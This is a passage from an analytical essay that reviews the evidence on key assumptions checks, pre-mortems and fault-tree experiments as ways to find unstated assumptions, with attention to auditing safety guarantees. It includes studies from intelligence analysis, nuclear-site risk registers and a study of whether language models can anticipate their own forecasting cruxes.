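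Each assumption carried a different risk. Looking only for men was fairly safe. Assuming that the sniper acted alone was riskier, because a witness who saw two people together in a car might not think them worth reporting. Assuming that he was white was worse, since officers could have met the right man and let him go. The assumption about military training was true of the older of the two men, but it would have excluded his 17-year-old accomplice. Assuming that the sniper drove a white van was perhaps the worst of the five. Even if that was true, the police had 70,000 vans to check, and the assumption encouraged everyone to ignore any other vehicle he might be using.

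Taking the description apart also shows how uncertain it was as a whole. Suppose an analyst gives the five assumptions probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 50%. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is

$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 \approx 0.21$$

So an analyst who thought every one of the assumptions at least as likely as not should still have expected the full description to be wrong. (These probabilities are invented, and the real ones would not be independent.)

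Whoever wrote the example already knew who the sniper was. They could choose a case in which three of the five assumptions had failed, and they knew which three when they wrote the assessments. Davis warns that once events have removed the uncertainty, critics overestimate how well they would have handled a problem and underestimate how hard it was for the people who faced it. The example illustrates the method, but it isn't evidence that a check run in October 2002 would have led to the sniper any sooner.

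Even with hindsight, the assessments don't separate the true assumptions from the false ones. The false assumption that the sniper acted alone gets the same rating as the true one that he was male, and a higher rating than the true one that he had military training. If the check had helped, it would have done so by discouraging the police from ruling people out too early.

A more basic limitation, for anyone who wants a complete list, is that all five assumptions in the example were already in the description. The example shows how to challenge stated assumptions but not how to find unstated ones. One unstated assumption might have been that the vehicle witnesses noticed near a shooting belonged to the sniper, and nobody could find that by splitting the description into its parts.

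### One check in 63 documents

Artner, Girven and Bruce tried to find out how often American analysts use structured techniques and what difference the techniques make. They interviewed managers and specialists in analytic methods, held a focus group with analysts, and read three small sets of intelligence documents. One set came from the National Intelligence Council, which draws on all the agencies for its assessments.

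| Documents | Total | No explicit technique | What the others used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments posted in two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 23 | Three used alternative scenarios. One each used an assumptions check, two teams arguing rival hypotheses, and a set of indicators |
| National Intelligence Council products posted in July 2014 | 14 | 10 | Two centred on a technique (scenarios and a "what if" exercise). Two mentioned one in a box or appendix |
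| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013 on four issues | 20 | 12 | Five used alternative scenarios. One each used brainstorming, indicators and historical analogies |

Of the 63 documents, 18 showed some sign of a structured technique, and only one relied on an assumptions check. Analysts may have run checks in private and not mentioned them. Artner and colleagues think this is unlikely for most of the CIA assessments, because almost all of those assessments included a note on how the analysts did their research.

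The one assessment that relied on a check was about how several parties would behave in a volatile situation. Its analysts identified four key assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each, they weighed the evidence for and against it, noted what they did not know, worked out what would follow if it was wrong, and looked for signs that it had once been correct but no longer was. For each assumption, an appendix gave their confidence in it, any dissenting views, and how much the conclusions depended on it.

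Artner and colleagues consider this effective analysis. They say the check helped the analysts discuss a range of plausible outcomes and what might change them, though they doubt it would have suited a senior official who wanted a single prediction. Their review does not cover whether four was the right number of assumptions. RAND's own planners found 23 assumptions under one Army concept and 72 under another. A single judgment may well need fewer than a military doctrine, but the analysts could also have missed some or cut too many.

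The reviewers also found a National Intelligence Council memo that relied on a crucial assumption they considered open to challenge. They thought it needed an explicit check of the evidence for and against the assumption, and at least a brief look at what would follow if the assumption was wrong. Many of the council's documents list their key assumptions near the beginning but offer no alternative hypotheses. Analysts can apparently make a habit of listing assumptions without testing them. The memo is also slight evidence that outside readers can spot such problems, since the reviewers noticed this one by reading critically, without running a formal check.

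In general, the documents that used a technique covered a wider range of outcomes and separated assumptions from judgments more clearly. This separation was particularly clear in the few that explicitly used assumptions checks. Most of the CIA assessments that used no technique presented a consensus view, left its assumptions unstated and unquestioned, and predicted that current trends would continue, though some were still excellent.

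This difference should not be attributed entirely to the techniques. The analysts chose when to use them, and every document that used one dealt mainly with an open question about the future, where it is natural to discuss several outcomes. A paper built on alternative scenarios will also do well on any standard that rewards considering alternatives. The reviewers relied on their own judgment of quality and did not assess whether the analysis was accurate.

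None of the 18 used a technique mainly to settle a factual question about the past or present. Whether Iraq had chemical weapons in 2002 was such a question, and analysts' failure to answer it correctly made the techniques popular. Artner and colleagues think assumptions checks might help with such questions by making the reasoning easier to follow, but they had no example to examine.

They warn readers not to apply their conclusions to intelligence products in general. The sample was small, and they meant it to show how to do a larger review. They also write that there is "little or no evidence" on whether individual techniques counter the errors they are meant to.

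### Who uses the techniques, and which have evidence behind them?

Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one American intelligence agency and interviewed 15 of them afterwards. One in three said they never used structured techniques, regardless of what the law required.

In RAND's interviews, almost everyone said that many analysts find the techniques too time-consuming, especially for reports with short deadlines. But in his survey, Coulthart found no significant relation between time pressure and use of the techniques (p = 0.74), though with only 80 respondents he could have missed a modest effect. Analysts who had been trained in the techniques were more likely to use them, and so were those who believed the techniques were valuable, though that relation was weaker. A survey like this can't show whether training leads people to use the techniques or whether keen users seek out the training.

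Coulthart evaluated twelve core techniques through a systematic review of a random sample from a large body of research. He found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: analysis of competing hypotheses, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. The key assumptions check is not among the three, but it could lack good evidence because few people have studied it rather than because it fails.

His more detailed findings qualify the results even for the three that passed. Face-to-face collaboration reduced creativity, which is a problem for in-person brainstorming. Weighting evidence by its importance seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which is the central idea of analysis of competing hypotheses. He confirmed both findings in an experiment, but with only 21 graduate students of intelligence. He also found that conflict tends to improve the quality of analysis.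 That might favour a check in which people sincerely challenge one another, but staged conflict may backfire. Artner and colleagues cite research in which appointing a devil's advocate did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes left them more confident in the view they already preferred.

Analysts' confidence is a poor measure of whether a key assumptions check improves their analysis. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) tells analysts that the more techniques they use, the more confidence they will have in their assessments. If the techniques don't work, analysts will be just as wrong as before, but more confident. A regulator who reads "we ran a key assumptions check" at the top of a list could be falsely reassured in the same way.

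### The case against

In 2018 Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made two main objections to structured techniques as a group. One was that the techniques treat biases as though people could err in only one direction. Analysts can be underconfident as well as overconfident, so a procedure meant to reduce overconfidence may overcorrect, and nobody was measuring whether it did.

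A key assumptions check looks open to this objection, because challenging an assumption usually makes people doubt it more. Suppose a judgment depends on five independent assumptions, each of which really has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all five hold is $0.95^5$, or about 77%. If an hour of challenges persuades the group to lower each estimate to 85%, the result drops to $0.85^5$, or about 44%. The group would then think a sound judgment more likely to fail than to hold, without having any new evidence.

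Their other objection is that the techniques may add noise, meaning random variation between judgments that ought to agree. Many of the techniques break a problem into small parts on the theory that small judgments are more reliable. But the analyst then makes many more judgments, each with some error, and has to combine them. Chang and his colleagues argued that nobody had tested whether this reduces noise or adds to it, and they suspected that on balance it makes judgments less reliable.

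In another article that year, Mandel and Tetlock argued that the techniques had spread through social pressure, without anyone having shown that they worked. In their view, influential people in powerful organisations endorsed the techniques, and nobody wanted to fall behind accepted best practice.

The closest controlled evidence comes from experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses, and it is mixed. In this technique, analysts list hypotheses and evidence in a table, mark whether each item of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, and reject the hypotheses with the most evidence against them. Artner and colleagues describe two experiments with analysts at military intelligence centres, published by the Joint Military Intelligence College in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing made the analysts much more accurate in one experiment and had little effect in the other. In a 2004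 experiment by the research organisation Mitre, analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes), but only among participants with no professional background in intelligence.

A later experiment, which Mandel published with Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami in 2018, was less encouraging. Intelligence analysts who had just learned the technique and used it on a problem were slightly less accurate than analysts from the same cohort who had not learned it. The researchers then cut the error by more than half by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and averaging them across analysts.

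None of these experiments tested a key assumptions check, and it isn't obvious how far their results apply to one, because filling in a table of hypotheses differs from listing premises. One critic whom Artner and colleagues cite complains that the table requires a very large number of judgments based on unstated assumptions. If so, analysis of competing hypotheses itself needs an assumptions check.

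### Transparency, insight and accuracy

Defenders reply that accuracy is the wrong test, or at least not the only one. They say the techniques are meant to make reasoning transparent and produce insight, and few of them claim that a procedure can replace expertise. Artner and colleagues compare this idea of intelligence to the work of football scouts, who help a coach prepare for the other team but don't have to predict who will win. Tetlock found that building alternative scenarios made forecasts less accurate, but defenders answer that agencies use scenarios to outline several possible futures, not to predict which will happen.

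Advocates have also argued that a technique has "face validity" if it was designed to correct a proven error in human thinking and appears to do so. This is a weak standard, though it is a reason to test a technique. People thought well of many medical treatments on similar grounds before anyone ran a trial.

Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose a compromise in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*. They describe analysts' three main functions as forming judgments, preparing forecasts and generating insights. They want analysts to keep using structured techniques and add forecasters' methods, such as explicit probabilities and carefully worded questions. This seems sensible, and it would make analysts easier to test, since an explicit probability can be scored once the outcome is known. But the paper supports only part of the defenders'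 reply, because forecasting is one of the three functions and a forecast has to be accurate to be much use.

The defenders are right that transparency is valuable in itself. An official who can see that a judgment depends on four assumptions can reject one and work out what follows, and an auditor of a safety guarantee would benefit in the same way. But the list doesn't show assumptions that nobody wrote down, and a clear list may draw attention away from them.

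For an audit, the most important measure of a technique is its recall, the share of the assumptions present that it finds. Critics ask instead about accuracy, meaning whether the technique leads analysts to better final judgments, but a technique could improve recall without improving those judgments. Analysts could find a missing assumption, conclude that it is probably true, and leave their judgment unchanged. An experiment that scored only the judgment would record no benefit, even though the list of assumptions was more complete.

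The objection about pushing too far is therefore less serious for an audit than for a forecast. Examining an unnecessary assumption wastes some time, but that is usually a much smaller loss than overlooking an assumption that would void the guarantee if false. Noise is more worrying, because if two equally capable groups check the same judgment and identify different key assumptions, each has missed something the other found.

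Who takes part may matter as much as the procedure. Davis describes a "paradox of expertise": the people who know most about a subject are often the slowest to accept that it is changing. After the Berlin Wall fell, one senior analyst remarked on a nearly perfect correlation between the depth of his colleagues' expertise and the time they took to see what was happening. This suggests inviting outsiders to challenge the experts' assumptions.

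However, outsiders tend to defer to experts. Before the 1973 war, the chairman of the committee responsible for warnings suspected that an attack was coming. In two successive weeks he told the CIA's Middle East experts so, but both times he gave way because they had studied the region for years and he had only recently begun to read about it in detail. An outside auditor could easily defer in the same way to the engineers behind a mathematical proof.

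As a simple precaution, everyone can write their own list of assumptions before anybody speaks, which also fits Coulthart's finding about face-to-face groups. The standard steps of a key assumptions check don't require this, but a pre-mortem begins with people writing on their own.

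## What is a pre-mortem, and does it find what other reviews miss?

In a pre-mortem, team members imagine that their project has failed and explain why. The name comes from the post-mortem, in which doctors find out why a patient died, too late to help the patient. The psychologist Gary Klein invented the pre-mortem more than thirty years ago so that project teams could learn the same kind of lesson while they could still change the plan.

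People around the world now use pre-mortems, but there is little research on them. Most of the experiments measured how confident people felt about a plan afterwards. Only one of the experiments described below checked whether the technique helped people find something a real project had missed.

### From a failure to an assumption

The standard account is Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Once the team knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For the next few minutes, everyone independently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally consider impolitic to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

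McDermott (2023), of the research organisation Mitre, suggests describing a crystal ball that shows the failure but not its cause. She gives people two minutes to write and asks for reasons more specific than "budget, time, or management". A training sheet on Klein's method, *pre mortem*, tells teams to revisit the list every three or four months so that they notice problems as they emerge, which makes the list work rather like RAND's signposts.

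Contractors at American nuclear sites run a longer version, described in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) by the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), an association of firms that operate facilities for the US Department of Energy. The facilitator asks the team to imagine a failure so embarrassing that former colleagues avoid each other's eyes in the street. People may then write in silence for up to twenty minutes, and the facilitator moves on when fewer than a fifth are still writing. EFCOG also recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project, who is more likely to challenge what everyone else accepts.

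A pre-mortem produces reasons for failure, which are usually easy to turn into assumptions. In a session at a very large company, one executive imagined that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest in it waned when the chief executive retired. The plan therefore assumed that the chief executive would stay, or that the next one would care as much. Another executive blamed a government agency for revising its policies, so the plan also assumed that the policies would last. The reasons should be specific, as McDermott advises. "Poor management" becomes the assumption that the managers are good, which, like the assumption that the world model is accurate, is too vague to be much use to an auditor.

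Suppose the engineer who proved that an insulin pump never overdoses its patient holds a pre-mortem. The leader says that a patient wearing the pump has been in hospital with an insulin overdose, although the proof contains no mistakes. The team must explain how the patient got too much insulin. Somebody may well ask where else insulin could have come from, which could easily lead the team to think of a second pump.

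The best reason to expect a pre-mortem to find what other reviews miss is that it starts from the failure. The verifier starts from the engineer's equation, but an overdose can happen whatever variables the engineer chose, so a team that starts from the overdose is less likely to be limited by that choice. Somebody still has to think of the second pump, though. The team will also explain only the failure that the leader describes, so if the leader announces a missed deadline, the team will suggest only reasons for the delay.

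### Thinking harder and speaking up

A pre-mortem could work for two different reasons. The first is that people may think harder when they explain a failure than when they consider whether there will be one. Someone asked whether a plan might fail can easily decide that it probably won't and stop there, while someone told to assume it has failed isn't finished until they find a reason. Explaining a future event as though it had already happened is called prospective hindsight.

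A pre-mortem also makes dissent safe. Pointing out flaws in a colleague's plan can look disloyal, but in a pre-mortem the leader has asked everyone to do it, and finding many flaws looks better than finding none.

Klein's best-known example seems to be mostly about dissent. A team planned to give military air-campaign planners a set of new algorithms. In the pre-mortem, a member who had sat silently through a lengthy kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms was poorly suited to some of the laptops used in the field. Users would have to wait hours for answers they needed quickly, and he thought the project could not work unless the team solved this. The algorithm's developers already had a powerful shortcut but had hesitated to mention it. The team used the shortcut, and the project was very successful.

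The plan assumed that the software would run quickly on the laptops in the field, but one person in the room apparently knew that it would not. The developers knew how to fix the problem but had not mentioned that either. So the session got people to share what they already knew, which is very useful but different from discovering something that nobody knew.

Safe dissent can therefore reveal assumptions that people are keeping to themselves, but not ones they haven't noticed. If everyone on the engineer's team takes it for granted that a patient wears one pump, they could speak frankly and still never mention a second. Someone has to think of the possibility first. Prospective hindsight might prompt that thought, and so might a wild card who has worked with patients.

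McDermott gives an example of how easily people suppress a concern. In 2022 she attended a class on the pre-mortem that Klein taught at a conference in Orlando. He gave the participants time to read the agenda, then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, which turned out to be part of the lesson. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but had explained them away.

At her first pre-mortem with Klein, two decades earlier, she had felt pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged in the room. So she wanted to impress people by finding a problem, whereas in the ordinary discussion she deferred to an expert. A pre-mortem could therefore help an outside auditor who might otherwise defer to the engineers behind a guarantee.

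Another of Klein's examples is harder to classify. A senior executive attributed a research project's imagined failure to the team having too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. No one had mentioned time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting. The executive may have been worried about the review all along, or may have thought of it only when asked to explain a failure. We usually can't tell which from a success story, so even from a large collection of them we would learn little about how well the technique finds unrecognised assumptions.

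How safe people feel also depends on who will see the list. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, describe using the technique on American defence strategies and plans. From 2002 to 2007 Miller led an outside team that reviewed military concepts for the Pentagon. In a couple of dozen reviews, the team and the concept's sponsors always learned something new from the pre-mortem. But a plan's internal opponents could use a list of its faults against it, and somebody could leak the list to the press or Congress. Participants might also water the plan down in a futile effort to remove all risk. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held their pre-mortems "in a trusted group and without a written record".

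An audit for a regulator needs a written record. A company could hold its pre-mortem in private and publish only the resulting list of assumptions, but someone at the company could then leave an awkward one off the list. The regulator could attend instead, but then a team member who had kept quiet about an assumption might continue to do so. So a pre-mortem is probably better at revealing suppressed assumptions to a team than to the people who oversee the team.

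### Thirty per cent more of what?

According to Klein, 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". His article cites no other research. Other people have repeated the figure. For example, EFCOG's guide to pre-mortems says the technique improves people's ability to identify risks by up to 30%.

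Collins points out in *The premortem* that Mitchell and her colleagues compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen. Those who imagined it as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their result can't show that people identified more of the correct ones.

A 30% increase in the number of reasons helps an audit only if the extra reasons reveal more missing assumptions. Suppose a guarantee's list of assumptions omits five load-bearing ones. A team asked what might go wrong writes down 20 reasons, three of which each point to a different missing assumption, so its recall is three out of five, or 60%. Another team, told that the guarantee has failed, writes down 26. If the six extra reasons are as good on average as the first 20, they will reveal another $6 \times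 3/20 = 0.9$ missing assumptions on average, raising recall to 78%. If the six are far-fetched or repeat earlier reasons, recall will stay at 60% and the auditors will have a longer list to check.

It isn't clear which outcome is more likely. People may write their best ideas first and then pad the list. But an unrecognised assumption is by definition one that didn't come to mind easily, so it might be more likely to turn up near the end. To find out, somebody has to judge each reason instead of just counting them.

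### Less confident, but about what?

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested Klein's own procedure in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. Some held a pre-mortem, while others listed the plan's pros and cons, or only its cons. The pre-mortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most among those who had done the pre-mortem.

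Veinott and her colleagues credit both the pre-mortem's focus on reasons for failure and the certainty that the failure has happened. People who listed cons were also looking for faults, so the certainty may explain the difference in results, although the two tasks differ in other ways.

But losing confidence in a plan is an improvement only if the plan is worse than people thought. The experiment measured the students' confidence, which a worry can reduce whether or not it is justified. The later rise in confidence is also hard to interpret, because it may simply reflect how far their confidence had fallen. If people feel better once they have dealt with every problem on their list, they may also worry less about problems that aren't on it.

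A smaller experiment tested whether imagining any definite outcome would lower confidence as much as imagining failure. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott showed 53 students an email from their university's IT department saying there might have been a security breach and giving them five days to change their passwords or lose network access. One group imagined that the plan had failed completely, another imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Each student rated the plan from 0 to 100 before and after. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than the others (p = 0.024), and only they differed from the control group. Imagining a definite outcome therefore lowered confidence only when that outcome was failure.

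The researchers also asked 43 students to do a pre-mortem either alone or in a group and found no significant difference in confidence. They take this as a sign that working in a group does no harm, but with 43 people they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The poster reporting both experiments concludes that the procedure led to better idea generation. But its results are ratings of confidence and of how well the students thought they understood the plan, which don't show whether anyone had better ideas.

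*Premortem light* (2016) reports a more practical test. Forty-eight members of the officer-training programme at Michigan Technological University worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a shortened pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of evaluating a plan for the other half. Teams produced better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made significantly fewer errors when they used the pre-mortem, and the course took no longer overall.

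This is better evidence than a confidence rating, because the cadets had to carry out their plans. Each team was also compared with itself, so the result can't be explained by better teams happening to get the pre-mortem. Some of the errors they avoided may well have come from assumptions they would otherwise have overlooked. But a team can also make fewer errors because it spent a few extra minutes thinking about the plan, or because its members understood it better. Nobody counted the false assumptions in each plan, so the results don't show how many the pre-mortem found or missed.

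### Blaming the weather

The most serious evidence against the pre-mortem comes from *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022), which reports three studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. The researchers preregistered the three main studies, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data.

| What people tried to do | Participants | Paid for the outcome? |
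|---|---|---|
| Predict the basketball playoffs | 937 | Yes |
| Predict results in fantasy football | 708 | Yes |
| Achieve a health goal | 615 | No |
| Solve anagrams (the pilot) | 85 | Yes |

In each study, people made a prediction or set a goal. Some then imagined a bad outcome and gave at least two reasons for it. Depending on the study, others imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. They could also try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing their prediction.

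The pre-mortem made people less confident, as it had in the earlier experiments. But they were more likely to blame their imagined failure on causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less likely to mention their own skill or effort. Both effects were clearest in comparison with people who had imagined success. People who did a pre-mortem were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results.

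These findings deserve some caution. The details come from a conference poster, *Problems with Premortems*, which has little room for methods, and the study's entry in the Academy of Management's 2022 proceedings adds nothing about them. Klein also designed the pre-mortem for teams with a shared plan, whereas the participants worked alone on their own goals, so it could not make dissenting from a group safer for them.

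Even if the result is right, blaming outside causes could be more useful in an audit than it is for someone who blames the rain for not getting fit. Many of the assumptions missing from a guarantee are about things its designers don't control, such as whether a patient wears another pump or boards an aircraft. A designer who blames a failure on the patient wearing two pumps has found a missing assumption, that the patient wears only one. This helps the audit if somebody writes the assumption down instead of treating the failure as the patient's fault.

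The bias would do more harm when the missing assumption comes from the designer's own work. In the pump example, the engineer used one symbol for both the dose ordered and the dose delivered. An engineer inclined to blame outside causes might say the hardware was faulty and never look at the symbol. It would make sense to include people who had no part in writing the proof, since they have no reason to protect it. The same reasoning supports EFCOG's wild cards, though the poster did not test them.

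A study of teams also gives some support to the finding that people took no more action than before. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held pre-mortems early in a year-long project to make a video game. On average, a team found 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, yet surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs.

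There was apparently no comparison group, so the teams might have changed even less without a pre-mortem. Still, they identified a problem, thought of solutions and then mostly left the complexity unchanged. This matters less for an audit than for a project, because a regulator who receives a list of missing assumptions can insist on a response, whereas a team of game developers decides for itself whether to act.

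### The torpedo

*How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) describes an experiment that is much more relevant to an auditor. The paper defines a black swan as a risk that is hard to predict and potentially catastrophic. The experiment used a historical project to improve a torpedo, and tested whether people could find the risks that the original project had missed.

In the study Collins describes, the researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. All the teams then received the same plan, which was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had a contact fuse. A contact fuse sets the torpedo off when it hits something, and a proximity fuse sets it off when it gets close. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the plan.

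A panel of senior academics then scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. They rated every risk for creativity and plausibility, and a risk counted as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 on both. They rated the recommended changes for creativity and usefulness. They also checked each team's risks against the black swans that had occurred in the historical project.

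The pre-mortem teams identified significantly more quality risks, recommended better changes, and were more successful at identifying the black swans. According to the researchers, this was because the pre-mortem made it easier for team members to offer different perspectives and harder for them to deliberately ignore a problem.

The comparison with history makes this experiment relevant to completeness. In the other experiments, nobody knew what there was to find. Here the panel had a list of real omissions, so it could tell whether a team had found something missing or merely listed a lot of worries. An unnoticed risk is also closely related to an unstated assumption. Gallop observes in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, his dissertation on the same research, that unidentified risks "are implicitly assumed and unmanaged". For example, a project team that has not thought of a fuse going off too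 early is assuming, without saying so, that it won't.

The result is encouraging but limited. The 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, which makes between 17 and 25 teams, so each technique probably had about ten. All the teams worked on the same plan. The dissertation reports that the pre-mortem was superior in three of its hypothesis tests, which suggests that it did not do better on every measure.

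The list of black swans is also incomplete, because it contains only the risks that the original team missed and that then occurred. A project may have many other unnoticed assumptions that happen to be true, and a team that found one of those would get no credit for finding a black swan. These assumptions matter for a guarantee, which has to cover every plausible situation. A technique could also do better than brainstorming and still miss most of the black swans, for example by finding four in ten where brainstorming found two.

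It is also unclear which part of the pre-mortem made the difference. Conventional brainstorming groups talk from the start, and EFCOG complains that the most vocal members dominate while the others follow. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which groups that brainstormed together produced fewer unique ideas than people who brainstormed alone. If the torpedo experiment's brainstorming teams worked in the conventional way, the pre-mortem teams may have done better because they began by writing on their own, and imagining a failure may have added little. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups a silent writing period and vary only whether they were asked to imagine that the plan might fail or that it already had.

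If pre-mortems work mainly because participants write independently, a key assumptions check that begins the same way might work just as well. Having many writers would also make sense, and a team short of people might ask a language model to be one of them.

### Asking a language model

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* that how the team asks matters a great deal. They studied forecasts rather than pre-mortems, but they asked a similar question, which was whether a language model can say in advance what its conclusion will depend on. They call a factual question a crux if a model's separate attempts at the same forecast disagree on it and the answer could have changed the conclusion.

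In their main experiment, a model forecast the winner of each of 59 college basketball games nine times. The researchers compared every pair of forecasts for a game and extracted the cruxes, the questions on which the two took different sides. They also gave the same model all the scouting reports behind the forecasts and asked it to predict the cruxes without seeing the forecasts. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive. One crux in its actual forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

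To compare the two lists, the researchers drew up to 25 cruxes from each and grouped those that had the same meaning. On average, 13.4% of the groups contained cruxes from both lists, compared with the 39.2% expected if the cruxes had been shuffled between the lists at random. On 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the overlap was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% for a random shuffle. So the cruxes the model predicted were mostly about different things from the ones its forecasts depended on.

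Comparing complete attempts worked much better than asking for a list. On average, a set of five of the nine basketball forecasts contained 61% of the distinct cruxes found in all nine, and the total was still growing at the ninth. A team that wants a language model's help with a pre-mortem would probably do better to have it explain the failure in full many times, from scratch each time, and compare the explanations than to ask it once for the key assumptions.

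This finding has limitations. Small models wrote most of the forecasts, and larger models might predict their own cruxes better. On the Metaculus questions, the model that predicted the cruxes had no access to the web pages that the forecasts drew on. Every crux counted equally, so some that the model missed may have been unimportant.

The main limitation for finding unstated assumptions, though, is that a crux is by definition a point on which the attempts differ. If all nine attempts rest on the assumption that a patient wears one insulin pump, comparing them won't reveal it. Nine people writing silently in a room can likewise correct each other's individual oversights, but not one they all share.

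### Thirty-nine pre-mortems at a nuclear site

The largest record of pre-mortems in practice comes from the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility. Contractors there tried the technique soon after Klein's article appeared in 2007. They identified 46 risks in the first session, which took about two hours, and the site adopted the method for early-stage projects. In 2017 the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG) reviewed 39 of the site's pre-mortems, held over almost eight years.

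The pre-mortems had yielded 1,232 risks. A session took about three hours and yielded between 11 and 60 risks, with an average of 32. For projects the average was 34, and EFCOG calculates that the team identified and recorded one risk every three and a half minutes. It concludes that pre-mortems find risks far more efficiently than other techniques, and recommends them to the other contractors.

EFCOG says that other methods produce a fraction as many risks, but it gives no figures to support this. No group of similar projects used another method under the same conditions, and nobody assigned projects to methods at random. The reviewers were also assessing a technique that their own industry had already adopted. Finding risks quickly doesn't show that the list is complete, since a team that is still finding a new risk every three and a half minutes when the session ends may have stopped too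 early.

After a pre-mortem, projects at the site usually went on to a more methodical review, which EFCOG calls an assessable element review. The team divided the project into activities, such as design, permitting, construction and testing, and looked for further risks in each one, using checklists and similar aids. Of the 425 risks that ended up in the projects' official registers, the pre-mortems had found 313 (74%) and the later reviews found the other 112.

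The pre-mortem went first, so the 74 to 26 split doesn't show that it finds more risks than the methodical review. The pre-mortem got credit for every risk that both methods would have found, and the later review could add only what was left. If the teams had done the methodical review first, it might have found most of the 425 risks. The teams also knew more about their projects by the time of the later review, as EFCOG acknowledges.

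Some of the risks that the pre-mortems missed were serious. Of the risks they found in 19 projects, 13% were graded high and another 6% were classed as force majeure, meaning major events beyond anyone's control. EFCOG says that the later reviews found serious, moderate and low risks in essentially the same proportions. If those two categories also made up 19% of the 112 later risks, the pre-mortems missed about 21 serious risks, or roughly one per project if the 425 risks came from the same 19 projects.

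EFCOG accepts that a pre-mortem "will never capture all the risks", but expects it to capture most of the significant ones. That makes it worth half a day for a project manager, though perhaps not for someone auditing a guarantee. A second review can find many of the remaining risks.

The 74% does not tell us the pre-mortems' recall. To calculate that, one would have to divide the 313 risks they found by all the real risks, including those that neither review found. If there were $u$ of these, and every risk on the register was real, the recall was

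$$\frac{313}{425 + u}$$

which is 74% only if $u$ is zero. If the two reviews together missed another 100 risks, it was about 60%, and if they missed 400, it was about 38%. The registers contain no information about $u$.

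## Can anyone tell how many assumptions a list still lacks?

As with the risk registers at the Savannah River Site, people who compile a list of assumptions can count only the ones they found. The easiest way to estimate what is missing is to ask a knowledgeable person whether the list looks complete, but experiments that began in the 1970s suggest that people are bad at judging completeness.

### Half a diagram

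A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that fails to start. It had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. These branched into more specific causes, such as leaving the lights on. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems".

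Some college students saw the whole tree, while others saw one without three of the six main branches. The researchers warned everyone that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. For every 100 trips delayed by a starting failure, the students estimated how many delays each branch caused. Students who noticed that their tree left out the ignition system should have counted ignition failures under "all other problems".

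The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results for both groups:

| Who | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share that would have allowed for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
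| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column adds up the shares that people who saw the whole tree gave to the missing branches and to "all other problems". Students who saw no ignition branch mostly gave its share to the branches they did see. They blamed the battery for 43% of delays, compared with 26% among students who saw the whole tree.

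Slovic and his colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gap as the students, but the mechanics' results look slightly better than that. With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", and the students about 16%. There were so few mechanics that the difference could be chance, but later research found a similar pattern. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject still allowed too little for the missing branches, but they were more accurate than people who knew less. An expert reader is therefore better than a novice at sensing that a list has gaps, but is still likely to underestimate them.

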